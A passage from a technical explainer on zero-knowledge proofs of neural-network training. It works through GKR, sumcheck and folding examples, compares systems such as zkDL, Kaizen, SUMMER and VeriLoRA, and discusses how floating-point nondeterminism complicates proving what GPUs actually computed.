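One such reduction is short enough to do by hand. Take a layer with two gates, 3·2 = 6 and 4·5 = 20. The auditor picks a random u, say 2, and the trainer claims that the weighted sum (1 − u)·6 + u·20 equals 34. To prove this, the trainer draws a line through the two left factors, a(t) = 3 + t, another through the two right factors, b(t) = 2 + 3t, and a third through the two weights, e(t) = 3t − 1. The trainer then sends the product of all three:

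g(t) = e(t)·a(t)·b(t) = 9t³ + 30t² + 7t − 6

The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = −6 + 40 = 34, picks a random t, say 3, and works out g(3) = 528. The auditor can compute e(3) = 8 without the trainer. The trainer supplies a(3) = 6 and b(3) = 11, and the product 8·6·11 = 528 matches g(3).

The auditor now has two claims about the layer below, one for a and one for b. If every claim led to two more, their number would double at each layer, so GKR merges them. The trainer draws a line through the two values, 6 + 5s, and the auditor picks a random s, say 4. This leaves a single claim, that a certain weighted sum of the four inputs equals 26. The random choices determine the weights, and the auditor can confirm that 6·3 − 9·4 − 8·2 + 12·5 = 26. (In a general circuit, the sums also contain polynomials that describe which gates are connected.)

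A circuit with L layers needs L of these reductions, one after another. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor's time as n·poly(L, log S) for a circuit with S gates, L layers and n inputs. Making a circuit much wider therefore adds little to the auditor's work, because the time depends on S only through its logarithm, but every additional layer means more messages and more checking.

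An unrolled training run is close to the worst kind of circuit for such a protocol because it has so many layers. Even the one-weight training step worked by hand earlier takes five: multiply w by x, add −y, multiply by x, multiply by −lr, and add w. At that rate, 3,125 steps take 15,625 layers. The reductions also run backwards, from the last training step to the first, and each cannot start until the previous one has produced its random point.

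Systems that work on a flat list of constraints don't have this difficulty, because their witness contains every intermediate value. They can check each constraint directly, regardless of the circuit's depth, but they need more memory and must commit to more values.

### Computing in order, proving in any order

Once a training run is over, the trainer has the weights from every step and can prove the steps in any order or in parallel. The training itself has to be sequential, because computing step 900 requires the weights from step 899.

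In the one-weight example, the first step took the weight from 3 to 19. If the second record has x = 1 and y = 5, the second step gives 19 − 2·(19 − 5)·1 = −9. To prove the second step, the trainer needs only the weight before it (19), the second record and the weight after it (−9), so one machine could prove the first step while another proves the second.

When steps are proved separately, the auditor also has to know that each step starts exactly where the last one ended. Otherwise, a trainer could prove a correct first step from 3 to 19 and a correct second step from 20 to −10. Both proofs would be valid, but no run of the algorithm contains both steps. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof of each step includes hashes of the state before and after the step. The hash after step 899 has to match the hash before step 900. The state must include the optimizer's running averages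 as well as the weights, or the trainer could change the averages between steps.

Proving steps in parallel finishes the proof sooner but doesn't reduce the total computation. If proving takes a thousand times as much computation as training, a training run that took one GPU a day needs a thousand GPU-days of proving. A trainer with a thousand GPUs could finish that in a day, but proving the steps one at a time could take years.

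The trainer also has to commit to all those intermediate states, which a single GKR proof of the unrolled circuit would avoid. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, quote 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to and prove one polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients. Such a polynomial can hold 26 copies of the 10 million weights. At this rate, the 3,125 states of the example run would take about 15 hours.

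For the largest models, even storing the states is a problem. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, calculates that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes about 810 GB in the 16-bit format used for training, and that copies for 100 steps take 81 TB. As 32-byte field elements, a single copy would take 13 TB. A trainer who can reproduce the run exactly can save states only occasionally and recompute the rest when the proof needs them.

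### Stacking many steps into one wide circuit

Proving each training step separately makes no use of the similarity between steps. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* addressed a similar case in 2013, where the same sub-computation runs on many independent pieces of data. In an earlier system, the auditor's work grew in proportion to the number of copies, and the paper aimed to make the required work grow much more slowly. Training steps are not independent, because each uses the result of the last, but once commitments fix the state between them, the trainer can prove them as if they were.

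Sun and colleagues built zkDL on this idea. The commitments around every ReLU already split the run into separate pieces, one for each layer of each step. zkDL places the same operation from many of these pieces side by side, which turns the deep, narrow circuit of the unrolled run into a shallow, wide one that suits sumcheck.

The GKR example above already shows how this works. Its two products, 3·2 and 4·5, could have come from step 1 and step 900. The sumcheck combined them into the single product 6·11, and nothing in the calculation depended on when the trainer had computed them. For N matrix products Z⁽ⁿ⁾ = X⁽ⁿ⁾W⁽ⁿ⁾, the corresponding equation is

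Σₙ eₙ · aᵀZ⁽ⁿ⁾b = Σₙ eₙ · (aᵀX⁽ⁿ⁾)·(W⁽ⁿ⁾b)

where a and b are the random weights for rows and columns, as before, and the eₙ are random weights for the products themselves. Each doubling of N adds one round to the sumcheck. The test network has seven weight matrices of 1,024 by 1,024, so 1,024 training steps contain 7,168 forward products of that shape. Thirteen extra rounds are enough to cover them all.

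The operations in a stack must have similar shapes. A convolution (the basic operation of many image models) needs a different sumcheck from an ordinary matrix product, so the two don't stack well. Stacking small matrices with a large one requires padding the small ones with zeros, which adds work for the prover. Some stacks share only some of their matrices. The forward pass uses the weights of every layer, while the backward pass skips the first layer's weights because training doesn't need the gradient of the data. Sun and colleagues add another sumcheck to show that the shared matrices are the same in both stacks. Commitments to the old weights, the new weights and the gradients tie each step to the next.

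In theory, a trainer could stack the entire run, but would then have to keep all T states until the end. zkDL instead divides the run into groups of steps. The trainer computes one group, commits to its steps and proves them together before starting the next group.

Sun and colleagues tested this on one Nvidia A100 GPU with the same fully connected ReLU network, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results per training step for a batch size of 64.

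| Steps proved together | Time to prove | Commitments | Proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stacking, reverse order | 49 s | 750 kB | 85 kB | 46 s |
| 1 (layers stacked) | 6.2 s | 270 kB | 12 kB | 6.3 s |
| 4 | 1.9 s | 120 kB | 3.4 kB | 1.9 s |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 61 kB | 0.88 kB | 0.84 s |
| 64 | 0.85 s | 30 kB | 0.34 kB | 0.56 s |
| 256 | 0.84 s | 15 kB | 0.091 kB | 0.33 s |
| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.033 kB | 0.19 s |

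The proof time of less than a second per update in the paper's abstract is an average over steps proved together, and it holds only for groups of 16 or more. A step proved alone takes 6.2 seconds. Stacking steps gives the GPU more to do in parallel, though in theory the amount of arithmetic stays the same. The gain stops at about 16 steps because the GPU's memory is full and data has to move in and out during the proof. (At 32 bytes each, the weights from 1,024 steps would take 328 GB, while an A100 has 40 or 80 GB.) The batch size hardly matters, presumably because the weights and gradients far outnumber the values that depend on the batch. At a batch size of 16, the time in the last row would be 0.85 seconds instead of 0.86.

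The auditor gains more than the trainer from large groups, because the commitments, the proof and the checking time keep shrinking after the proving time levels off. For a group of 1,024 steps, the trainer needs about 15 minutes in total and the auditor needs a little over three minutes, which is slow for checking a succinct proof. Sun and colleagues attribute the slowness to a checking procedure that runs mostly in sequence and so makes little use of the GPU.

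At these rates, proving the example run of 3,125 steps would take about 45 minutes instead of 42 hours. The total still grows in proportion to the number of steps. The result is also for an easy kind of network, with no attention, no softmax and no activation function other than ReLU.

### The first measurements: logistic regression

Garg and colleagues published the first measurements of a proof of training. Their logistic regression run used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB in all, in batches of 1,024 records. The run takes about 1 second normally and 11.5 seconds in a finite field, which excludes the time for rounding and the activation function.

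The proof has three parts. The online part covers the training itself and took the prover 518 seconds. Checks on the committed data took another 3,690 seconds. The offline part prepares random values and needs neither the data nor the model. Garg and colleagues estimated its size but did not implement it. Without the offline part, the prover took about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training, or 366 times as long as training in the finite field. They ran the code on a single processor thread and describe it as far from optimal. The auditor needed about 26 seconds, which is longer than the training took, but the auditor never sees the data.

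The data checks take most of the time, but the trainer does them only once per dataset and can reuse them for another model. Only the online part grows with the number of training steps, and each batch adds 765 kB to the proof. One pass over the data takes 256 batches and adds 196 MB. Ten passes would add about 2 GB, half the size of the dataset.

### Three objections to generic proof systems

Garg and colleagues designed their own protocol because they saw three obstacles to using a generic succinct proof system: holding the whole trace in memory, representing real numbers in finite fields, and doing the heavy computation that the cryptographic operations require. An earlier attempt to prove a linear regression with the Ligero++ system ran out of memory at 2,000 records on a machine with 64 GB, even though it was proving only that the final model had a low error, not that the training was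 done correctly.

Later work has largely removed the memory obstacle for long runs. *Scribe*, by Baweja, Mishra and colleagues, keeps the prover's intermediate values on disk and arranges the proof so that it reads and writes them in sequence. Its prover handles circuits of 2²⁸ (about 268 million) gates with 2 GB of working memory. Nair, Thaler and Zhu (2025) reduce the memory needs of Jolt, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs, and expect this to slow it by less than a factor of two. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (2025) gives a theoretical construction whose memory grows roughly with the square root of the trace's length, so a trace a million times longer needs about a thousand times the memory. Recursive proofs also avoid holding the whole run in memory, and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues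 (2024), made them practical for a network with 10 million parameters.

Proving even a single step of a large model can still take too much memory. Xia and colleagues describe a LoRA fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters whose proof allocates about 2.9 TB in total. It fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. For a model with 13 billion parameters and texts of 2,048 tokens, the prover needed at least 45 GB, so a 40 GB card could not run it. An 80 GB card finished in 327 seconds. Where they could measure the time spent moving data, it was at most 8% of the total. Memory therefore mainly determines whether a given machine can produce a proof, and has much less effect on how long the proof takes.

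Lookup tables and shared range checks have made the mismatch between real numbers and finite fields less of an obstacle than in 2023, but the newer systems still prove a fixed-point version of the training. Das and colleagues have designed a version of GKR in which the prover and verifier both compute approximately, as ordinary hardware does, but this result is so far only theoretical.

The overhead of the cryptography has changed least, even though models have become vastly larger. Xia and colleagues put the time needed for Liao and colleagues' LoRA proofs at about a thousand times that of the training step. Garg and colleagues gave the same overhead as a minimum in 2023.

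Some of the proving time is the same in every step and might be avoidable. Each proof has to "open" the commitment to the model's frozen weights, which means showing the committed polynomial's value at a random point. For the model with 7 billion parameters, this took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. Since LoRA never changes these weights, the trainer commits to them only once, and Xia and colleagues suggest merging the openings from many steps into fewer, larger ones. A trainer who updates all the weights has to commit to the full model again after every step.

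## Can the proofs of single steps be joined into one proof of the whole run?

If a trainer proves every training step separately, the auditor has to check one proof per step. In ZkAudit, which works this way, the trainer derives the order of the records from a public source of random numbers and then proves gradient descent one batch at a time. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, one step on a single image with MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, took between 47.5 and 328 seconds to prove and about 10 milliseconds to check. The proving time nearly doubled with each extra bit of precision, because more precise numbers require larger lookup tables. A trainer can save work by starting from a public pre-trained model and freezing some layers, which then need only a forward pass. Audits cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

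Liang and colleagues list the size of a ZkAudit proof as about 9 kB. For 3,125 steps, the auditor receives 28 MB of proofs and needs about half a minute to check them, which is manageable. A run of a million steps would produce 9 GB of proofs and take almost three hours to check.

Separate proofs also give a cheating trainer more chances to succeed, but these chances only add up. With 50,000 records and 3,125 steps, there are at most about 62,500 places where something could go wrong, and 16 extra bits of security make up for that. The ZkAudit paper calls for far more than necessary, multiplying the bits of security by the number of hashes, commitments and proofs.

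### Putting the last proof inside the next one

Recursion reduces all these proofs to one. The circuit for step t checks two claims:

- The training step on batch t turns the state with hash h(t−1) into the state with hash h(t).
- The trainer knows a valid proof that the run up to that point led from h(0) to h(t−1).

The first step has no earlier proof, so its circuit instead checks that the run starts from the agreed initial weights. The first proof covers the run from h(0) to h(1), the second from h(0) to h(2), and so on. The auditor receives only the last proof. If it is valid, the trainer must have had a valid proof for the previous step, and the same is true of each earlier step back to the first.

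In the earlier one-weight example, the first proof shows that the weight went from 3 to 19. The circuit for the second step contains the three constraints that lead from 19 to −9, plus the entire procedure for checking the first proof. A trainer cannot start the second step from 20 instead, because that would require a valid proof of a run that ends at 20, which the trainer cannot make.

Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation, or IVC. It suits training well because the trainer doesn't have to decide the number of steps beforehand. It also solves the memory problem of the unrolled circuit. After proving a step, the trainer can delete the witness for that step, and so never has to hold much more than one step in memory at a time.

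### Why checking a proof is expensive inside a circuit

A laptop can check a short proof in milliseconds, but the check consists largely of operations that circuits handle badly, such as the hashing needed to recompute the random challenges. An ordinary hash such as SHA-256 works on individual bits, so a circuit needs tens of thousands of constraints to hash a single block of input. Designers therefore use hash functions built from additions and multiplications in the field.

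Another is the arithmetic of elliptic curves, which many commitments use. The coordinates of a curve's points usually belong to a different finite field from the one the circuit uses. The circuit then has to imitate arithmetic modulo one prime with arithmetic modulo another, cutting each number into pieces and range-checking them. The systems with the shortest proofs also use pairings, operations on curve points that let a verifier check a product of two hidden numbers. Beal and Fisch's *Mira* attributes the high overhead of the early recursive systems to the pairings in the circuit for each step.

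The trainer incurs this overhead at every step. Recursion also works only if checking a proof takes much less work than the computation the proof covers. Otherwise the circuits keep growing, because each one has to check a proof about the one before it, which may already include such a check. zkDL would be a poor candidate for recursion because checking a single step took about as long as proving it.

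### Folding two claims into one

Folding avoids most of this work by postponing the proof. The trainer merges the claim about each new step with a running claim about all the earlier ones, and proves only the final merged claim.

Take the constraint w·x = a from two steps of the example, 3·2 = 6 and 19·1 = 19. Simply adding the two doesn't work, because (3 + 19)·(2 + 1) is 66 and 6 + 19 is 25. Nova, one of the best-known folding schemes, gets round this with a looser kind of constraint:

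a·b = u·c + e

An ordinary constraint has u = 1 and e = 0. To fold the two claims, the trainer needs a random number r, say 4, and adds r times each value in the second claim to the matching value in the first. This gives a = 3 + 4·19 = 79, b = 2 + 4·1 = 6, c = 6 + 4·19 = 82 and u = 1 + 4·1 = 5. Since a·b is 474 and u·c is 410, e has to be 64. This is r times the "cross term" 3·1 + 19·2 − 6 − 19 = 16, which comes from multiplying values from different steps.

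The trainer has to fix the cross term before learning r. Suppose the trainer claims that 19·1 = 20 and declares a cross term T. The folded constraint then holds only if (15 − T)·r = r², so r must be 0 or 15 − T. Modulo 97, the false claim passes for at most two of the 97 possible values of r. In a field of realistic size, the chance that it passes is negligible.

A real circuit has millions of constraints, and the trainer folds whole vectors of values in the same way. Checking each fold involves only the commitments. With a suitable scheme, the commitment to "first vector plus r times second vector" is the first commitment plus r times the second, so a few operations on an elliptic curve are enough. The circuit for each step contains this check instead of a full verifier. Beal and Fisch say that recent schemes need far less computation for this than pairings in a circuit would.

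Mira directly folds claims that involve pairings. When joining many existing proofs, it was 5.8 times faster than the best earlier system and used 9.7 times less memory. The Mira paper applies it to inference, where a prover can split a model by layers, but not to training.

Training suits folding because every step has the same circuit. But the trainer still has to compute every value in each step's witness and commit to it, and folding doesn't reduce that work.

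### Kaizen

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* introduced Kaizen, the first system to chain proofs for a deep network. After each step, Kaizen produces a new commitment to the model and a short proof that covers all the training so far. The trainer can stop whenever the model is good enough, and the proof stays the same size regardless of the number of steps.

Kaizen proves each training step with a GKR-style proof, built from sumchecks and adapted to gradient descent. It then joins these proofs by recursion, using a verifier for GKR-style proofs inside the circuit.

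A large part of that verifier's work would be checking the openings of polynomial commitments. Kaizen reduces this work with commitments that the prover can aggregate. For example, if one polynomial has the value 9 at some point and another has the value 16 at the same point, then the first plus twice the second must have the value 41 there. If the multiplier is random instead of 2, one opening of the combined polynomial is enough to check both values. Openings from many steps can share one computationally heavy check in this way.

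The preprint of February 2024 tested Kaizen on a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. Proving one step took 22 minutes. The proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. According to the preprint, Kaizen is 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs and needs at least 224 times less memory. At that ratio, a generic recursive proof would take almost 16 hours for one step on 16 small images. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey, lists the generic schemes in this comparison as Fractal, Halo and Nova.

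Liang and colleagues, citing the later conference version, give 882 seconds of proving time per step, a 1.63 MB proof and 130 milliseconds to check it. They list the commitment to the weights separately, at 218 seconds. The proving and commitment times total a little over 18 minutes, so some of the apparent improvement on the preprint's 22 minutes may come only from differences in what the figures include.

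One pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 3,125 steps with batches of 16. Proving those steps at 882 seconds each would take about 32 days. Since every step changes the weights, the trainer presumably also has to make a new commitment each time, which would bring the total to about 40 days. At the preprint's speed, it would be 48 days. Image classifiers usually train for dozens of passes, and fifty passes would take more than four years even without the time for commitments.

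The network in the test was also small. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that it has fewer parameters than the original VGG-11, so the full network would take longer to prove. In that paper's method, an auditor re-runs the training instead, which the paper reports was about 220 times more efficient than Kaizen on the same task.

### Why zkDL is a thousand times faster per step

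Sun and colleagues proved a step of another network with about 10 million weights in less than a second when they proved at least 16 steps together. Kaizen's 882 seconds is about a thousand times as long. We can learn very little from this gap about how much time recursion adds.

Part of the reason is hardware. Sun and colleagues wrote zkDL for a GPU, which can run the many independent operations in sumchecks and commitments in parallel.

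The networks also differ more in computation than in size. In zkDL's fully connected network, each record uses each weight once in the forward pass. A convolutional network such as VGG-11 reuses the same small set of weights at every position in the image. With the standard layout for images of 32 by 32 pixels, VGG-11 needs about 153 million multiplications per image for the forward pass. Including the backward pass, a batch of 16 takes about 7.3 billion, compared with 1.8 billion for zkDL's batch of 64. That accounts for a factor of about four, if Kaizen's version has the standard layout.

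The systems also differ in what the auditor receives and how long the audit takes. zkDL proves up to 1,024 steps as a group, without putting a verifier inside a circuit, and gives the auditor a separate proof for each group. For 3,125 steps, the auditor receives about 27 MB of commitments and proofs and uses about ten minutes of GPU time. With Kaizen, the same auditor would receive 1.63 MB and finish in 130 milliseconds.

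For a run of this length, an auditor would probably not insist on the second option, because it would take weeks of extra proving to save ten minutes of checking. The single short proof becomes worthwhile when the run is much longer, or when thousands of customers each want to check it.

### SUMMER

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025), a more recent paper, makes chained proofs of training considerably more efficient, at least for recurrent networks. These networks read a text one character at a time and carry a "hidden state" from each character to the next.

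Each training step of a recurrent network contains a loop, because the network applies the same weights at each position in the text. The backward pass must trace the error back through all these positions. The proof must show that the hidden state passed correctly from one position to the next and that the weights were the same throughout. Li and Fan use sumchecks for the arithmetic. For softmax and tanh (an S-shaped function common in recurrent networks), they use the lookup equation with sums of fractions shown earlier. They use Merkle trees to fold the commitments and proofs from successive steps.

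For a character-level model with 12 million parameters, the prover took 70.1 seconds per step. At that rate, proving 3,125 steps takes two and a half days. The final proof was 165 kB, and checking it took 20 milliseconds. Li and Fan report that the prover was 8.5 times faster than their recursive baseline and needed 11.6 times less memory.

SUMMER is therefore more than twelve times faster per step than Kaizen for a model with slightly more parameters, and its proof is a tenth of the size. The two systems prove the training of different networks on different data, so the ratio is only a rough guide to progress, but it suggests that Kaizen's 15 minutes per step is well above the minimum possible.

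### Fine-tuning language models

No published system chains proofs of full training steps for a model with billions of parameters. Proofs at that scale cover only LoRA fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues suggest starting with LoRA because it changes so few of the weights.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of a system first published as zkLoRA. It proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. The earlier version took 249 seconds to prove one step on a single text for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is less than a third of Kaizen's time, though the model is 1,300 times as large. The prover runs on a GPU and doesn't have to prove updates to the 13 billion frozen weights. VeriLoRA also doesn't join the proofs of single steps into one proof.

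Proving 3,125 steps at 249 seconds each would take nine days and cover only 3,125 texts, since each step uses one. Joining the proofs would take extra computation. Xia and colleagues note that a trainer can fold per-step LoRA proofs into a single certificate for the whole run.

The LoRA system with the AdamW circuit, from October 2025, reportedly takes 16.8 seconds to prove a step on texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.7 minutes to join 10,000 step proofs on four GPUs. The auditor checks the final proof in 181 milliseconds. If these figures are accurate, joining adds only 0.3% to the proving time.

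These numbers warrant more caution than any others in this area. The paper presents them as measurements averaged over three runs, but its description of the experiments doesn't name the language model or give its size. The larger of the two main datasets has 200,000 examples, so an epoch in batches of 64 should take 3,125 steps, but the paper gives 10,000. The proofs also grow from 220 kB for one step to 4.1 MB for the whole run, although recursion should keep them about the same size. Nearly all the headline results narrowly meet targets that the paper set beforehand. The design is reasonable, but the table below leaves out the timings because they can't be compared with others unless the model is known.

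| System | Model and data per step | Time to prove one step | Time for 3,125 steps | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (preprint) | VGG-11, 10 million weights, 16 images | 22 min | 48 days | one proof: 1.36 MB, 103 ms |
| Kaizen (later figures) | the same | 882 s | 32 days | one proof: 1.63 MB, 130 ms |
| SUMMER | recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70.1 s | 2.5 days | one proof: 165 kB, 20 ms |
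| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights, 1 image | 47.5–328 s | 1.7–12 days | 3,125 proofs: 28 MB, 31 s |
| VeriLoRA (as zkLoRA) | LoRA on 13 billion weights, 1 text | 249 s | 9 days | one proof per step |
| zkDL | fully connected, 10 million weights, 64 images | 0.86 s | 45 min | one proof per 1,024 steps: 27 MB, 10 min in total |

The steps in the table differ in size. Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove a step on 16 images, or 55 seconds per image, which is close to ZkAudit's fastest result. Both systems prove the training of convolutional networks, but ZkAudit doesn't join its proofs, so joining proofs is probably not the main reason for Kaizen's long proving time.

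### What remains for the trainer

When the proofs are chained, the auditor's work no longer depends on the length of the run, and the prover no longer has to hold the whole trace in memory. The trainer's total work goes up, because it is now the number of steps times the work of proving one step and joining that proof to the rest. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) observe that proving the entire training process inherently requires the prover to do work proportional to the number of iterations. Their own protocol doesn't prove the training process.

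The trainer can make separate proofs in any order, but a simple chain removes this advantage, because the proof for step 900 can't be complete until the one for step 899 exists. With a tree, the trainer proves all the steps in parallel, then joins neighbouring proofs in pairs and repeats this with the results until one proof is left. For instance, the proof from h(0) to h(1) and the one from h(1) to h(2) become a single proof from h(0) to h(2). Beal and Fisch describe the general form of this technique, "proof-carrying data", which can also divide the work among several provers who don't trust each other. For 3,125 steps, a tree needs 12 rounds of joining instead of 3,124 joins in a row, so the final proof is ready sooner, although the total work is no smaller.

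### Boosted trees keep their own history

Proving a neural network's training requires a chain of step proofs because each step overwrites the weights from the step before. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. *ZKBoost* takes advantage of the fact that the finished model still contains every tree.

To predict an outcome for a record, the XGBoost model starts from a base score. For each tree, it then subtracts (in this notation) the learning rate times the weight of the leaf that the record reaches. With a base score of 0.4, a learning rate of 0.5 and leaf weights of −0.6 and −0.2, the score goes from 0.4 to 0.7 to 0.8. Anyone with the finished trees can work out all three scores without repeating the search that produced the trees. For this record, the score of 0.7 is also the only information about the first tree that was needed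 to train the second.

The ZKBoost circuit therefore begins by running every record through every tree. It can then check the trees independently and in parallel. For each tree, it adds up the gradients of the records at the leaves and works upwards to the root. It checks that every split was the best one available and that every leaf has the right weight. Repeating the training directly would mean working from the root down and sorting the records into branches at each node without revealing which record went where, which takes a lot of computation in a zero-knowledge proof.

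The paper proves that this procedure accepts a model exactly when the training algorithm would have produced it, so the result is a full proof of training. A simpler version for random forests ran three to six times faster than Sparrow, the closest earlier system, and also hid the shape of the trees. The proof requires a fixed-point version of XGBoost, whose accuracy was within 1% of the ordinary version's.

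The proving work still grows with the number of trees, although the trees can now be proved in parallel. The auditor also has to take part, because the proof is an interactive protocol between the two parties. A regulator could use this for its own inspection, but it doesn't produce a short certificate that a customer could check years later.

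## Does the proof describe the computation the hardware actually ran?

ZKBoost proves the training of a fixed-point version of XGBoost, and the systems for neural networks described so far also prove training on scaled integers. But GPUs train neural networks in floating point. If a company trains a model in floating point and then proves a fixed-point version of the same run, the two runs end with different weights, so the proof doesn't cover the model the company deploys.

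### Floating-point sums depend on their order

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds a fixed number of significant binary digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, has 8 such digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The order of addition therefore changes the result:

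(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Using more digits doesn't eliminate the problem. Continental (2026), the car-parts manufacturer, gives the same example for 64-bit numbers, where it occurs at 2⁵³. The problem also occurs with small numbers. In an example from *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, adding 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.16 in 32-bit arithmetic and rounding the total to 16 bits gives 23.391 in one order and 23.375 in another. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing tools produce for neural networks.

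Each entry of a matrix product in training is a sum of a thousand or more terms. A GPU divides the terms among many threads and adds up the partial sums in an order that can depend on which thread finishes first. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) points out that programmers usually can't control this order, so the same program can give different results twice on the same machine. The problem is harder to remove between different types of GPU, because they differ in the number and size of their computing units and caches and so split up the same product differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that training runs of the same model on three types of GPU diverged from one another, even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings.

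### Small differences in a long run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the difference between fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic acceptable in inference but not in training, where the aim is to prove that a particular sequence of GPU operations took place. A rounding difference in inference affects one forward pass, whereas every rounding difference in training also enters the weights and so affects all later steps.

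In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, made a tiny change to one copy, and trained both copies with identical data order and randomness. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two runs diverge reliably. The loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, which indicates that the runs had settled on separate solutions. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same effect for an early change of size 10⁻⁷, about the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1.

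The sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones, so fine-tuning should be less affected, although more pre-training made some language models less stable. For a run from scratch, an auditor can't rely on checking that the final weights of a fixed-point run and a GPU run differ only slightly, because they may differ by more even when both runs were done honestly.

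### Training in the circuit's own arithmetic

A company can make the proof match the computation it ran by training with fixed-point numbers from the start. Fixed-point addition is integer addition, which is exact unless it overflows, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. If the rounding rule is also fixed, any two runs that follow the training procedure correctly produce identical bits on any hardware, and the proof covers the model the company actually has.

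This gives up the floating-point hardware that makes GPUs fast, and it may reduce accuracy. ZKBoost came within 1% of ordinary XGBoost's accuracy, which is encouraging for decision trees but weak evidence about large neural networks, where the optimizer has to square very small gradients without the results rounding to zero.

Recent Nvidia GPUs support one integer format well, multiplying 8-bit integers and adding the products in 32 bits. Even in the worst case, the 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 such products without overflow, which is more than the sums in today's largest layers need. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that if training used this format, the results would not depend on the order of addition, and Freivalds' test could be applied to the GPU's own results. They also note that no frontier model uses it for all of its pre-training, so its effect on accuracy at that scale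 is untested.

If a developer runs the fast floating-point version first and proves an integer version afterwards, the proof would still be about the integer replay. Somebody would have to decide how far the two results may differ, and in training the two versions could end as quite different models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for proving samples of language model inference, discusses this approach for answering users in 16-bit floating point but leaves it as an open question.

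### Proving floating point exactly

The June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the GPU's arithmetic unchanged and encodes the rules of floating point in the circuit. The circuit represents each number as three integers, for sign, exponent and mantissa. In BF16, 1.5 is 192 × 2⁻⁷ and 2.5 is 160 × 2⁻⁶. To multiply them, the circuit multiplies the mantissas and adds the exponents, which gives 30,720 × 2⁻¹³, or 3.75. The product of two 8-bit mantissas has at most 16 bits, so it fits into a 32-bit floating-point number without rounding.

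Adding this product to the running total is harder. The circuit has to shift the smaller number until the exponents match, add the mantissas, find the leading digit of the result and round it by the official rule. The size of the shift depends on the data, so the circuit has to allow for every possible shift. The design needs an estimated 30 to 50 constraints for the multiplication and 40 to 60 for the addition, or about 90 for the pair. The researchers haven't measured the true figure, which could be from 50 to 150 depending on the implementation. In fixed point, the multiplication and addition together take one constraint.

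A larger problem is that Freivalds' test no longer works. Suppose X is the single row (1, 1, 1), W has the rows (256, −256), (1, 0) and (1, 0), and the GPU adds BF16 numbers from left to right. The first entry of the product Z is 256, because BF16 rounds 256 + 1 back to 256 both times, and the second is −256. With r = (1, 1), Zr is 0. But Wr is (0, 1, 1), so X(Wr) is 2. Because the two values differ, the test rejects a result that the GPU computed correctly. Exact sumcheck fails for the same reason.

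The circuit therefore has to recompute each entry it checks, term by term and in the GPU's order. For the earlier layer with 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and a batch of 64, one forward product would take about 6 billion constraints. In fixed point, checking the product with Freivalds' test and rounding the results would take about 3.8 million, or 1,600 times fewer. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, one training step on 2,048 tokens would need roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ constraints. (The paper's own total is some 25 times higher, which doesn't match its figure for a single matrix product.) If 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion constraints per second, as the design assumes, proving that step would take about seven years. To avoid this delay, the design proves only randomly chosen entries of each product.

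A trainer could instead convert the floating-point numbers to exact integers and apply Freivalds' test to those. But the integers would be far too long for the design's 31-bit field, and splitting them into pieces would make each operation take about 121 times as much computation. The exact product also differs from the GPU's rounded one, so the circuit would still have to check the rounding. Doing so efficiently after thousands of successive additions is an open problem.

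The non-linear functions, by contrast, become easier to prove. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so a table can list the output of GELU for every input without approximation. A lookup takes about 15 constraints, and a 32-bit square root or division takes about 200. But matrix products, the part that sumcheck handles best in fixed-point systems, account for more than 99% of the constraints at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

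Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in native floating point. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest milestone in their plan. Their target is a network with at least a million parameters whose gradients match the GPU's bit for bit. If this were impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

### Making the GPU repeatable

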